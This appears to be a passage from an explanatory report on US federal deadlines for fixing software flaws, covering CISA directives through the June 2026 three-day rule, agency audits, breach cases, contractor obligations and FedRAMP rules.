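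Officials blamed the drop in the fourth year on a partial government shutdown, which sent many of the staff who fix flaws home for 35 days in late 2018 and early 2019. A rough calculation suggests that the shutdown explains much of the drop but perhaps not all of it. It could have delayed repairs of flaws that scans found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before, a window of 65 days, or 18% of the year. If flaws turned up evenly through the year, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw found in that window but matched the previous year's 85% on the rest, the share fixed in time would have fallen to about 70%. It fell to 61%. The difference may be because flaws bunched around the shutdown, or because staff needed months to clear the backlog afterwards.

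DHS also fell behind on its own work. A 2018 directive put it in charge of assessing agencies' most important systems. Agencies had named 212 systems in the top tier, and each needed two reviews every three years, or about 142 reviews a year in total. DHS completed 61 in the 2018 fiscal year and 73 in 2019. At the 2019 pace, three years' worth of reviews would take almost six years. The programme's manager told GAO that the department didn't have the resources to do them all. Outside assessors or the agencies were to review another 639 important systems, but they could not begin because DHS had not issued the guidance.

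DHS found 196 serious weaknesses in those 134 reviews, and agencies failed to fix 160 of them within the 30 days allowed. DHS also found the flaws in its scans, so outside detection alone doesn't bring quick repairs. Scans often find missing patches, but fixing a weakness found in a review can require an agency to redesign part of its network, which one agency expected to take more than a year.

Compliance with a 2017 directive on email and web security differed widely depending on the measure. In May 2019 agencies met each individual requirement on 83% to 99% of their internet domains, but only 7% of agencies met every requirement on every domain. Some of the delay was outside agencies' control, because more than 50 relied on email suppliers that didn't let them switch off an obsolete form of encryption. DHS granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline.

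### Shorter limits for what the scans could see

CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced the first directive in April 2019. It halved the time allowed to fix critical flaws and gave agencies 30 days to fix the next most serious group. It also counted the time from detection instead of from the weekly report, which could leave an agency with several fewer days for repairs. To offset this, CISA began emailing agencies within 24 hours of finding a new flaw in June 2019.

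When an agency missed a repair deadline, CISA sent it a plan that already listed the overdue flaws. The agency had three working days to add what was preventing the repairs, how it was protecting the systems in the meantime, and when it would finish. Agencies also had to stop blocking the addresses CISA scanned from, so that its scans could detect flaws.

Even when nobody blocked them, CISA's scans covered only fixed addresses of the older IPv4 type, and CISA relied on agencies to tell it which addresses were theirs. The scans left out changing addresses, newer IPv6 addresses and everything inside an agency's network. The percentages CISA could verify were therefore shares of only the flaws its scans could detect.

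### A due date for every exploited flaw

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, which created the KEV list, covered machines inside agency networks and those that outside companies ran for an agency. CISA adds a flaw to the list if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it. The directive left BOD 19-02 in force, so a flaw on an internet-facing server could have two deadlines.

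CISA chose to focus on exploited flaws because attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known ones. By the same figures, attackers used 42% of the exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days, which left agencies little time to patch first. CISA also can't set a deadline until it has evidence of an attack, so even an agency that patches on the first day does so after the first known victim was hit, and attackers may already have reached its machines.

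An agency that can't apply the fix in time must take the machine off its network or isolate it by cutting off most access. CISA grants no waivers, but it asks agencies with special difficulties to contact it.

CISA tracks agencies' progress mainly through the dashboards of its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which use data from the agencies' own tools. The directive requires CISA to report on this progress every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director, but not to publish the report. Audits of individual agencies give more detail.

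### The tax service

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), part of the Treasury, has its own watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). According to TIGTA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated* (2023), the IRS had between 494 and 5,976 overdue flaws from the KEV list at different points between September and December 2022. The list had only 866 entries by December, so these figures count a flaw once for each machine it affects. Some had been open since the day the directive came out.

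On 15 December, 91,559 IRS machines had at least one listed flaw. TIGTA could not work out how late most repairs were, because the IRS's dates were unreliable. IRS staff estimated that 75% of vulnerabilities had been fixed but then showed up as open again, with their original due dates, because they needed a further patch. The overdue count therefore includes both machines that staff had never patched and machines that they had patched once, on time. Both may be open to attack, but they reflect different problems. The IRS had also left 14 listed flaws out of its tracking because staff were copying the list by hand.

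The Treasury twice asked the IRS to take vulnerable machines off the network, 1,001 in all, and the IRS isolated 974 of them within four business days. That is much faster than the two-week limit, and isolation doesn't require a working patch.

None of those machines was essential to the tax filing season, which runs from January to mid-April. For machines that were essential, the IRS often wrote a plan to fix the flaw later or formally accepted the risk. CISA told TIGTA that neither step complied with the directive, because a vulnerable machine that is still running is out of compliance regardless of the paperwork. IRS executives answered that taxpayers had to be able to file their returns. Unplugging a filing server in March does certain harm to prevent possible harm. The IRS agreed to all four of TIGTA's recommendations and began testing a way to isolate vulnerable servers until staff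 had repaired them.

### The Interior Department

In July 2023, the Interior Department had 9,384 listed flaws that were at least 30 days overdue, according to its inspector general's 2025 report, *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk*. Of these, 4,634 were at least a year overdue. The department had about 201,000 machines, so there were nearly five overdue flaws for every hundred machines, though one machine can have several.

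The inspectors also reported that the number of flaws at least a year overdue had risen elevenfold, from 411 in July 2022 to 4,634. Much of that rise was inevitable, because the KEV directive was only eight months old in July 2022 and no flaw with a normal deadline could yet have been a year late. The 411 were presumably entries that CISA had given earlier deadlines. The 4,634 are still alarming, because each had spent more than a year on a list of flaws that attackers were known to use.

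The department's bureaus all worked under the same directive, but their results differed greatly.

| Part of the department | Share of machines | Share of flaws a year or more overdue | What the inspectors learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management | 19% | 50% | The bureau cited "priorities and lack of resources" |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 9% | 15% | It thought it had retired many of the machines, which were still on the network |
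| Office of the Secretary | 5% | 10% | Two offices were unsure which of them owned what |
| National Park Service | 27% | 8% | It had added its own scanning tools |
| US Geological Survey | 15% | 4% | It had put monitoring software on its computers |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 12% | 1% | It had added its own scanning tools |

Per machine, the Bureau of Land Management had at least twenty times as many of these old flaws as the Fish and Wildlife Service. DOI OIG attributes the three better-performing bureaus' results to extra tools that let them see more of their networks. It did not test other explanations, and a bureau that buys extra tools may also have more staff to act on what the tools find.

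The chief information officer's dashboard showed current flaws but not how long they had been open. Staff had to run their own queries to find out, and some bureaus didn't know how. As a result, they didn't consider age when deciding what to fix first. Reclamation and the Office of the Secretary had also accepted the risk of some listed flaws, as the IRS had, or were about to.

The department had no inventory of its own internet-facing systems and relied on CISA's scans to find them, but CISA relied on agencies to tell it which addresses to scan. A server the department had forgotten could therefore go unscanned without either agency noticing. Inspectors had raised a similar problem in 2018, and the department closed the recommendation in March 2021, saying it kept an inventory through yearly statements from its bureaus. The new inspection found no such process.

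Audits like this are slow. The inspectors told the department about the overdue flaws in May 2024, using data that was ten months old, and published their report in September 2025. The department responded to the warning by building a dashboard of overdue flaws.

Agencies can also reject their watchdogs' recommendations. In July 2026 an outside auditor found the Department of Veterans Affairs deficient in seven areas, including vulnerability management, in fiscal year 2025, according to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records that the department did not accept the recommendations. The department replied that many of the recommended actions were already under way or finished, or did not fully reflect the current state of its programme.

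### ColdFusion: a break-in after the deadline

On 14 March 2023 Adobe released fixes for a flaw in ColdFusion, its software for running web applications, as The Hacker News' *Adobe ColdFusion Vulnerability* (2023) reports. The flaw could let an attacker run code on the server. CISA soon added it to the KEV list, which by default gave federal agencies two weeks to fix a flaw that recent.

Attackers used CVE-2023-26360, a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, to get into a federal agency's server on 2 June 2023, 80 days after the fix came out, and into a second server on 26 June. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Adobe ColdFusion CVE-2023-26360 for Initial Access to Government Servers* does not name the agency. It was unclear whether the same people were behind both break-ins.

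The first server ran an early update of ColdFusion 2021, which the agency could have patched. The second ran ColdFusion 2016, which Adobe no longer supported, so the agency could comply only by upgrading the server or taking it off the network. Both were in the agency's pre-production environment, where staff prepare software before using it. Such machines are easy to overlook because nobody's daily work depends on them, but these two could be reached from the internet.

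The agency's security software raised alerts on both servers and blocked an attempt to take files that could contain passwords. The agency removed the second server from its network within 24 hours of the alert. The intruders had scanned at least three parts of the network, apparently to map it, but CISA found no evidence that they had reached other machines or taken any data.

### GeoServer: a break-in before the deadline

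Attackers breached another agency in July 2024, before its KEV deadline had passed. The agency used GeoServer, open-source software for publishing maps and other geographic data online. On 30 June, GeoServer's developers disclosed a critical flaw that let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. A patch was available. Attack code was public soon afterwards, according to Today's General Counsel's *CISA Issues Advisory on GeoServer Breach at Federal Agency* (2025), and monitoring services were tracking more than 16,000 GeoServer installations worldwide.

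CISA's investigators later found that attackers had entered one of the agency's GeoServers on 11 July, 11 days after the disclosure. CISA added the flaw to the KEV list on 15 July. On 24 July the attackers used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer. The agency had not yet patched that server, but its deadline under the KEV directive had not passed.

The other standing directive might have set an earlier deadline. It gave agencies 15 days from detection to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing server. If CISA's scans had spotted the second GeoServer in the first week of July, the deadline would have passed before the attackers got in. In its account, CISA mentions no such detection and judges the agency only by the KEV deadline.

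A shorter KEV deadline could have protected the second server but not the first. In June 2026 CISA revoked both directives and replaced them with a single rule whose shortest limit is three days, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. A deadline three days after the listing would have fallen on 18 July, a week after the attackers entered the first server. To keep them out of that server, the agency would have had to patch within 11 days of the disclosure, before CISA listed the flaw.

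Patching the second server on time would probably have made little difference to the damage, and the agency would still have had to find and evict the attackers. From the first server, they had moved to a web server and then to a database server, where they installed or tried to install web shells. They also guessed passwords and set up hidden connections to their own machines.

On 15 July, the day CISA listed the flaw, the agency's security software detected one of the attackers' tools on the first GeoServer and raised an alert, but nobody at the agency noticed. The web server had no such software. The agency discovered the break-in on 31 July, when an alert came from the database server. By then the attackers had been inside for almost three weeks.

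The agency contained the intrusion and then called in CISA, but its response plan had no procedure for working with outsiders. The agency couldn't give CISA's team remote access to its log system, so the investigators could not see all the logs at first. They also had to wait for the board that approves changes to the agency's systems before installing their own monitoring tools. The agency had not tested the plan for a long time, and CISA said an exercise could have exposed these obstacles beforehand.

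## The three-day rule of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both standing deadlines with a single rule, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies get three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and can leave the least dangerous until the next upgrade. They must follow the whole rule from 7 December 2026, so no government-wide results exist yet.

### The reason for the rule

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason for the change, because attackers' use of it "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. The "may" fits the evidence, since the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had barely risen by the middle of 2026. On the day of issue, Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters more bluntly that defenders "cannot afford to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited", according to AFCEA's *CISA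 Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. His point holds even if the typical attack starts no sooner than before. Automation lets attackers try every exposed machine instead of having to choose targets, so an agency can no longer expect them to overlook it.

Eight days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, 30 days to release "Binding Operational Directives and other guidance as appropriate". These had to speed up and prioritise the defence of civilian federal systems, expand programmes that supply defensive AI tools, and help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools.

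Directive 26-04 serves the first purpose, and Butera described it in almost the same words as the executive order. CISA had probably drafted much of it already, because even the hurried 2016 order on network devices took four weeks. The executive order added a due date but no legal power, since the directive rests on the 2014 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the executive order relies on existing funds, which leaves it unclear who will pay for the new tools and services.

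### Four questions and sixteen answers

To find a deadline, an agency answers four questions about a flaw and the machine that has it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates work on software flaws, defines the terms in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

- **Is the machine publicly exposed?** It is if strangers can reach it over the internet or another public network, wherever it physically stands.
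- **Is the flaw on the KEV list?**
- **Can attackers automate the attack?** They must be able to automate four steps reliably: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw.
- **Does the flaw give partial or total control?** Total control includes being able to read everything on the system. A flaw that gives full control only by a small chance counts as partial.

The table shows the deadline for each combination of answers.

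| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the KEV list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
| On the KEV list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not listed, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

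Butera summarised the table by saying that a flaw with three or more of the four attributes needs a patch within three days, and the table does set that deadline for all five such combinations. A KEV listing matters most of the four, because a listed flaw must always be patched within 14 days, even on an internal machine with none of the other attributes.

The old directives set no deadline for fixing an unlisted flaw on a machine inside an agency's network. The new one sets a 60-day deadline if attackers can automate the attack. But agencies now have longer to fix some flaws on exposed machines. The 2019 directive allowed 30 days for a high-severity flaw that CISA's scans found on an internet-facing system, and the new one allows 60 if the flaw is unlisted, it gives attackers only partial control and they can't automate the attack.

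Agencies have to do forensic triage only for listed flaws that give an attacker total control. This saves effort when nobody has evidence of an attack, but it also means an agency does not have to start looking for intruders exploiting a zero-day until CISA has learned of the attacks and listed the flaw.

### Two PHP flaws in the table

Two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, show how much the deadlines can differ. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes CISA's ratings of both.

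According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544* (2026), the first flaw is in a PHP function that compares very long numbers. An attacker can corrupt the program's memory by supplying a specially made number. On 30 July 2026 CISA recorded no known exploitation but rated the flaw automatable, with total impact. The second, in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-6735* (2026), lets an attacker build a link that runs code in the browser of someone viewing a PHP status page. CISA rated its impact partial and the flaw not automatable, presumably because the attacker needs a person to open the page.

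| Flaw | Exposed server | Internal server | Exposed, if CISA lists the flaw | Internal, if CISA lists the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparison | 3 days | 60 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days and triage |
| Status page | 60 days | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |

An agency that can't patch an exposed server in time can take it off the public internet. For the first flaw, that extends the deadline from three days to 60. If CISA then lists the flaw, the agency must patch the server within three days even if it is off the public internet, so an agency that moved a server inside its network and forgot about it could miss the deadline.

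The directive promises CISA's answers to three of the questions "for every CVE ID", but CISA did not have them all on the day of issue. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, calculated that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8% of CVE entries, which left agencies to judge the rest themselves. His company, VulnCheck, sells such ratings and so benefits from pointing out the gap, but the figure is easy to check against CISA's public data. Agencies also have a reason to underrate the risk. If an unlisted flaw gives total control of an exposed server, an agency has three days to fix it, or 14 if it decides that attackers can't automate the attack.

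Only the agency can determine whether a machine is exposed, so the directive requires agencies to identify and tag every machine that outsiders can reach, and to confirm their exposed addresses and domain names to CISA every quarter. The Interior Department had no inventory of its internet-facing systems in 2023, so it could not have used the table reliably then.

### Searching within 72 hours

CISA's guidance on triage sets out recommended steps, counted from the moment CISA adds a flaw to the KEV list, as Inside Privacy reported.

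| Hours after listing | Recommended step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw needs triage, call in the response team, set up communications that an intruder can't read |
| 2–24 | Copy data that would vanish when the machine loses power, then patch |
| 6–24 | Begin isolating affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder |
| 24–48 | Analyse the evidence for signs of access, spread or theft |
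| 48–72 | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

Triage could have helped the agency whose two GeoServers were breached in July 2024. The new rule would have required it to search both servers within three days of the listing, almost two weeks before it discovered the break-in.

The steps require people who can copy a machine's memory at short notice, perhaps on a weekend, because the deadlines run in calendar days, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* by InfusionPoints, which sells compliance services to agencies and cloud companies. A flaw that CISA lists on a Friday has a Monday deadline. Butera said CISA could help agencies with triage analysis, though a flaw in a common product would bring requests from many of them on the same day.

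### Early tests

Agencies had 60 days, until 9 August 2026, to update their policies for handling flaws. After 180 days, on 7 December, they must meet all the deadlines in the table. CISA began setting shorter deadlines before then for flaws it added to the KEV list. According to The Record, nearly all listed flaws had a three-week deadline earlier in 2026, and CISA rarely shortened it.

By August CISA was setting different deadlines for the flaws on its list. It allowed three days for a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that lets an attacker run code remotely (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). A 2015 flaw in libuser, a Linux component that manages user accounts, had a two-week deadline because an attacker must already have access to the machine to use it. On 8 September CISA listed a flaw in N-able N-central, which technology firms use to manage their clients' computers, and set a deadline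 of 11 September (The Hacker News, 2026).

The largest test came in October, from two other PHP flaws together known as PHP2Shell. They let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in, and they affected every PHP installation that served web pages, according to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026). On 21 October CISA urged everyone to install the fixed versions and said it had not yet seen any exploitation. By Sunday 25 October several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws. CISA added them to the KEV list on Monday evening and ordered agencies to patch by Thursday 29 October (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

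Thursday was three days after the listing, but eight days after CISA had urged everyone to install PHP's fixes and four days after the experts had working attacks. The full table could have set an earlier date. If CISA rated the flaws automatable with total impact, as their description suggests, the fix for an exposed server would have been due within three days even without a listing. Counting from 21 October, the deadline would have been 24 October, the day before the experts succeeded.

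The danger to agencies is harder to judge. When Greig asked about the listing, CISA pointed to its rule that "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. Companies had reported thousands of failed attempts, and two security firms had announced successful ones and then retracted the claims. On the same day, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that attacks had succeeded, while Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that their extent was unclear and that the feared mass attacks had not arrived. Counting attempts gives agencies earlier warning, but it also makes them do some urgent work on flaws that attackers can't yet use.

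Greig also found it unclear how many federal systems use PHP so, as with Log4j, outsiders can't work out what share agencies fixed. Across the whole internet, Censys, a company that scans it, counted 42 million PHP services and found that their owners had patched more than 10 million since 21 October, about a quarter in six days. At a constant rate, that gives a half-life of about 15 days, compared with the 43-day median in Verizon's study. Publicity evidently speeds up repair, but 30 million services were still unpatched, and many sites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them.

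### Can agencies meet the deadline?

CISA defends the rule on the grounds that few flaws are urgent. It found that only 1% of agencies' flaws would need a patch within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. If those shares applied to the 622 flaws in Microsoft's July 2026 release, about six would need a patch within three days and more than 370 could wait. Butera said CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

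The 1% figure is more persuasive than the 60% figure, which overstates how much compulsory work the new rule removes, because CISA's earlier directives never set a deadline for many of the flaws that agencies may now defer. The rule may still free some staff if agencies' own policies had required faster repairs, and it protects managers who leave minor flaws alone. Even 1% can mean many machines. In December 2022, the IRS had more than 91,000 machines with at least one listed flaw.

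Agencies have moved about this fast before, but mostly by disconnecting machines, as they did with Orion and at the IRS. Patching has been slower. In the best years of the 2015 directive, the median critical flaw on an internet-facing system took six days to fix, twice the new limit. That figure covers all critical flaws, and agencies might have been quicker with a smaller set. But they would have to be much quicker, since fixing 90% of machines in three days implies that the number of unpatched machines halves in less than a day.

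The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It noted that CISA's guidance does not address flaws with no patch, or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. Agencies that have severe difficulty installing a particular patch are to contact CISA. For a zero-day with no patch, CISA would probably still need an emergency directive, like the one it issued for Ivanti's gateways in January 2024.

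Agencies may also lack the staff to meet the deadline. They fell badly behind on repairs in the year of the 2018–19 government shutdown, when many of the staff who make them were sent home. AFCEA described the Trump administration's cuts to civilian agencies' budgets and staff as severe, though Butera remained confident that agencies could fix the worst flaws in time. The executive order directs the government's personnel office to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, but new recruits will take time to arrive.

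The new rule gives CISA more work. It has to rate each flaw, keep the KEV list current, scan agencies' exposed addresses and help with triage. In June 2026 it had an acting director and an acting head of cybersecurity. In October its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee its tracking of software flaws, was about to leave (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Her departure might not slow the agency down, but more than half of CVE entries already lacked a rating in June.

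CISA will judge compliance partly from its own scans of exposed machines and partly from the dashboards of its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme, which cover internal ones. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (June 2025) found that the programme still needed work, so the first figures for exposed machines should be more reliable than those for internal ones.

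On this evidence, agencies can probably meet the three-day limit for exposed systems they know about, if they are willing to disconnect what they can't patch. They are much less likely to meet it for forgotten machines, or for systems they must keep running, such as the IRS's filing servers. Small agencies may find triage harder than patching.

### What haste can break

Administrators delay patches partly because patches sometimes break things. An update may clash with other software on the same machine, so administrators usually test it first. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, sent to customers all at once, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Installing updates quickly can also be a security risk. In 2020 the agencies that promptly installed SolarWinds' updates were the ones that received the back door.

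In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The director of national intelligence attributed only the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. CISA's directives don't cover national security systems, so the NSA was not patching to meet the three-day rule. But its outage shows that urgent patching can cause outages even at an organisation with far more technical skill than most civilian agencies have.

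A rough calculation shows when skipping the test is worth the risk. Suppose an untested patch breaks a service one time in 100 and causes a day of downtime, while a break-in does as much harm as 100 days of downtime. Skipping the test then causes an average of 0.01 days of downtime. Waiting does more harm on average if the chance of a break-in during the test exceeds one in 10,000. The chance is probably far above that for an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are already using. It may be lower for an average flaw, because attackers exploit only about 1% of flaws and would also have to target this agency within those few days.

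The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rule that requires fast patching for a few flaws does less damage than one that requires it for all. An agency can lower the risk further by patching a few machines first and the rest some hours later, still within the three days.

Disconnecting a system avoids the risk of a bad patch but makes the service unavailable. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline in October while they dealt with the PHP flaws. The feared mass attacks had not come by the end of that month, so some of them went without their sites for a few days, possibly for no benefit, though they could not have known that beforehand.

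### Containing an intruder who is faster than the repair

A three-day limit does not stop an intruder who arrives on the first day and finishes on the second. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's test network, which had no human defenders, took 15.4 hours. Under CISA's triage schedule, analysis of the evidence begins only after 24 hours, and an attacker working at that speed could have finished by then.

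CISA addressed this problem in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert dated 30 November 2026 and written with Canada's cyber security centre. CISA reports "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA names five toolkits used for such attacks, including Cairn and Artex. The alert confirms that these attacks reach federal networks, but it doesn't show how often they succeed because it neither counts the incidents nor describes any in detail.

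According to CISA, the toolkits let attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more routes into each one, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they target. On 1 December, the FBI followed with Countershift, a six-step programme meant to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them sooner (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

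Much of CISA's advice is meant to limit what an intruder can reach. It includes taking systems off the internet, patching in the order that Directive 26-04 sets, and giving each account only the permissions it needs. CISA also advises agencies to use login checks that a fake website can't capture and to divide their networks so that a break-in at one gateway doesn't open everything behind it. In AISI's test, the models had to move between parts of the network, which such divisions are meant to slow.

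The rest of the advice concerns speed. The security news site ThreatRoundup summarises it as keeping logs in a central system that attackers can't alter, and raising an alert when activity comes in sudden bursts, when someone switches off security tools, or when a machine makes outgoing connections it doesn't normally make. Watching for unusual connections would have helped against both the SolarWinds back door and the basic Log4j attack. CISA also wants organisations to write and rehearse their responses beforehand.

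An alert helps only if someone is authorised to act on it. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency urged advance authorisation, which means deciding before an attack who may take which steps. In the GeoServer case, CISA's investigators had to wait for a board to approve their monitoring tools. An AI agent could continue its attack throughout such a delay, including overnight.

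Advance authorisation carries the same risk as hurried patching, because a duty officer who can cut off servers will sometimes cut off a healthy one. Agencies can limit the harm by deciding beforehand which systems they can do without for a few hours, and by requiring a second opinion for the others. That decision is fairly easy for a public website. A server that processes tax returns in March raises the same dispute that the IRS had with CISA over the KEV directive, and there are only minutes to settle it.

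## Contractors and cloud providers

Companies run many of the systems that federal agencies depend on, but a CISA directive binds only the agencies. An agency has to get the company to make the required repair, either through a contract or, for cloud services, through the certification that providers need to sell to the government. Directive 26-04 leaves little time for this, because its shortest deadline is three days.

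### Which company systems the directive covers

The directive doesn't bind contractors, but it covers contractor-owned systems that process federal data, as IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) explains. The agency remains responsible for repairing those systems.

Suppose a company hosts an agency's benefits database on one server and runs its own payroll on another, and both servers have the same dangerous flaw. The agency has three days to get the database server fixed. No directive sets a deadline for the payroll server, although an intruder who gets into it may be able to reach the database if the two servers share a network.

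The same rule applies to cloud services, whether or not they have a federal certification. IANS Research calls this "unusually onerous" and thinks it undercuts much of the reason for certifying providers. The complaint is fair, because an agency can't patch a server in someone else's data centre. But CISA has no power over the provider, so if the agency weren't responsible for the repair, nobody would have to answer to CISA for it.

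### From CISA's order to the subcontractor

Inside Privacy explained that Directive 26-04 applies to a contractor only if its contract requires compliance. The law firm Wiley expects contracting officers, the officials who can commit the government to a purchase, to start writing the new limits into companies' statements of work.

Until they do, an order has to go through several steps. The agency first has to know that a contractor is running the affected product on its behalf. Its technical staff can ask the company to patch at once, but usually only the contracting officer can change what the company has agreed to do. If a subcontractor runs the server, the company has to pass the request on, because the agency has no contract with the subcontractor. Confirmation that the work is finished then has to come back the same way.

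Each step might take only a day, but three such steps use up a three-day limit before anyone installs anything. A weekend leaves even less working time. When CISA listed a flaw on Friday 12 June 2026 with a due date of Monday 15 June, a contracts office that works only on weekdays had the rest of Friday and Monday.

The contract may also set a later deadline than the directive. If it allows 30 days for critical patches, the company can take all 30 without breaching the contract, even though the agency would be violating the directive. The company could reasonably ask for more money to work faster, and the two sides would have to negotiate during an emergency.

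A standing contract clause requiring companies to follow each directive as CISA issues it would remove most of these steps. In October 2023 the government proposed such a clause for companies that run federal systems, as a change to its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A companion proposal would have required contractors to report security incidents within eight hours. Both grew out of the executive order President Biden signed after the SolarWinds break-ins, and neither has been finalized. Each agency therefore has to write the requirement into its own contracts, so the same company may have to make repairs within three days for one department and within 30 days for another.

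### When silence counted as an answer

The process is shorter for cloud services because FedRAMP, which certifies them, emails every certified provider when a directive affects them, collects the answers and shares them with agencies. In *Responding to CISA Emergency and Binding Operational Directives*, FedRAMP asks agencies not to contact certified providers themselves, because duplicate questions slow everyone down. Agencies still have to question uncertified providers and check which version of a service they bought, since many providers run a commercial version alongside the certified federal one.

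This route failed in September 2025. On 25 September, CISA ordered agencies to examine and update their Cisco firewalls by the next day. FedRAMP's public guidance on the order, *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025), is dated 29 September, three days after the deadline. It told agencies to assume that a provider was unaffected if it had sent no response.

Many providers may never have received the question. FedRAMP (2026) later acknowledged that its messages about the order "systematically failed to reach" them because their inboxes and ticketing systems were poorly maintained. An agency that followed the guidance could have recorded a provider as safe when nobody there had read the email. FedRAMP has not published how many providers did not reply or how many of those ran the affected firewalls, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

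FedRAMP has since sped up. In February 2026, it notified providers of CISA's order on Cisco's SD-WAN products the same evening CISA issued the order. In April, when CISA sent agencies back to check their Cisco firewalls for a hidden back door, FedRAMP again notified providers the same day. It gave them until 29 April to answer, but agencies had to finish checking and updating their own devices by 24 April. An agency could therefore have dealt with its own firewalls at least five days before it learned about its cloud provider's.

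FedRAMP made providers keep a working security email address and began testing it every quarter. The July 2026 test was the first in which a provider could lose its certification for failing. Of 662 cloud services, 10 did not respond, even after FedRAMP had sent five emails and asked the agencies that used the services to help. The ten included services from Forcepoint, a security company, and the federal arm of Accenture, a consulting firm. Their providers had until 4 August to produce a plan or lose their certification the next day.

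A 99% response rate is a great improvement, but the test was easier than an emergency. Providers had a week to fill in a form, some still answered late, and FedRAMP has not yet published response times. An order like the one on Cisco firewalls allows a day to find and update equipment.

### New repair rules for cloud providers

In August 2025, FedRAMP began working on new rules for finding and fixing security flaws. It planned to make them compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. On 16 June 2026, six days after CISA issued Directive 26-04, FedRAMP moved the compulsory date to 7 December 2026, the day agencies must meet the directive's full set of deadlines (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers that are not ready by then can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. Providers that are still not ready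 after 7 March will lose their certification.

Most certified services had been scanning for flaws once a month, which FedRAMP now called "insufficient". If a flaw becomes public at a random point in the month, a provider that scans every 30 days and learns of flaws in no other way will wait an average of 15 days for its next scan. The chance of a scan within three days is one in ten, so the provider would usually miss the deadline before it knew about the flaw.

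The new rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack. Agencies using CISA's table are tempted to call an attack hard to automate to gain time, and this default removes most of that temptation for providers.

The rules are looser in other respects. Providers must fix flaws on the KEV list by CISA's dates "unless there are valid technical reasons not to do so". For flaws in general, they may postpone the full repair once they have mitigated the flaw enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system from the internet. FedRAMP says CISA confirmed that providers who follow the rules will meet or exceed what the directive expects. Whether they do will depend on how often they cite technical reasons for missing CISA's dates and whether the mitigations work.

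### How providers have responded

FedRAMP used the July test to ask every provider to confirm that it would adopt the rules by 7 December (FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026)). The required form included this confirmation, so most of the 652 providers that responded presumably gave it. But providers risked losing their certification if they didn't reply, and they could agree in July without making any changes at that point.

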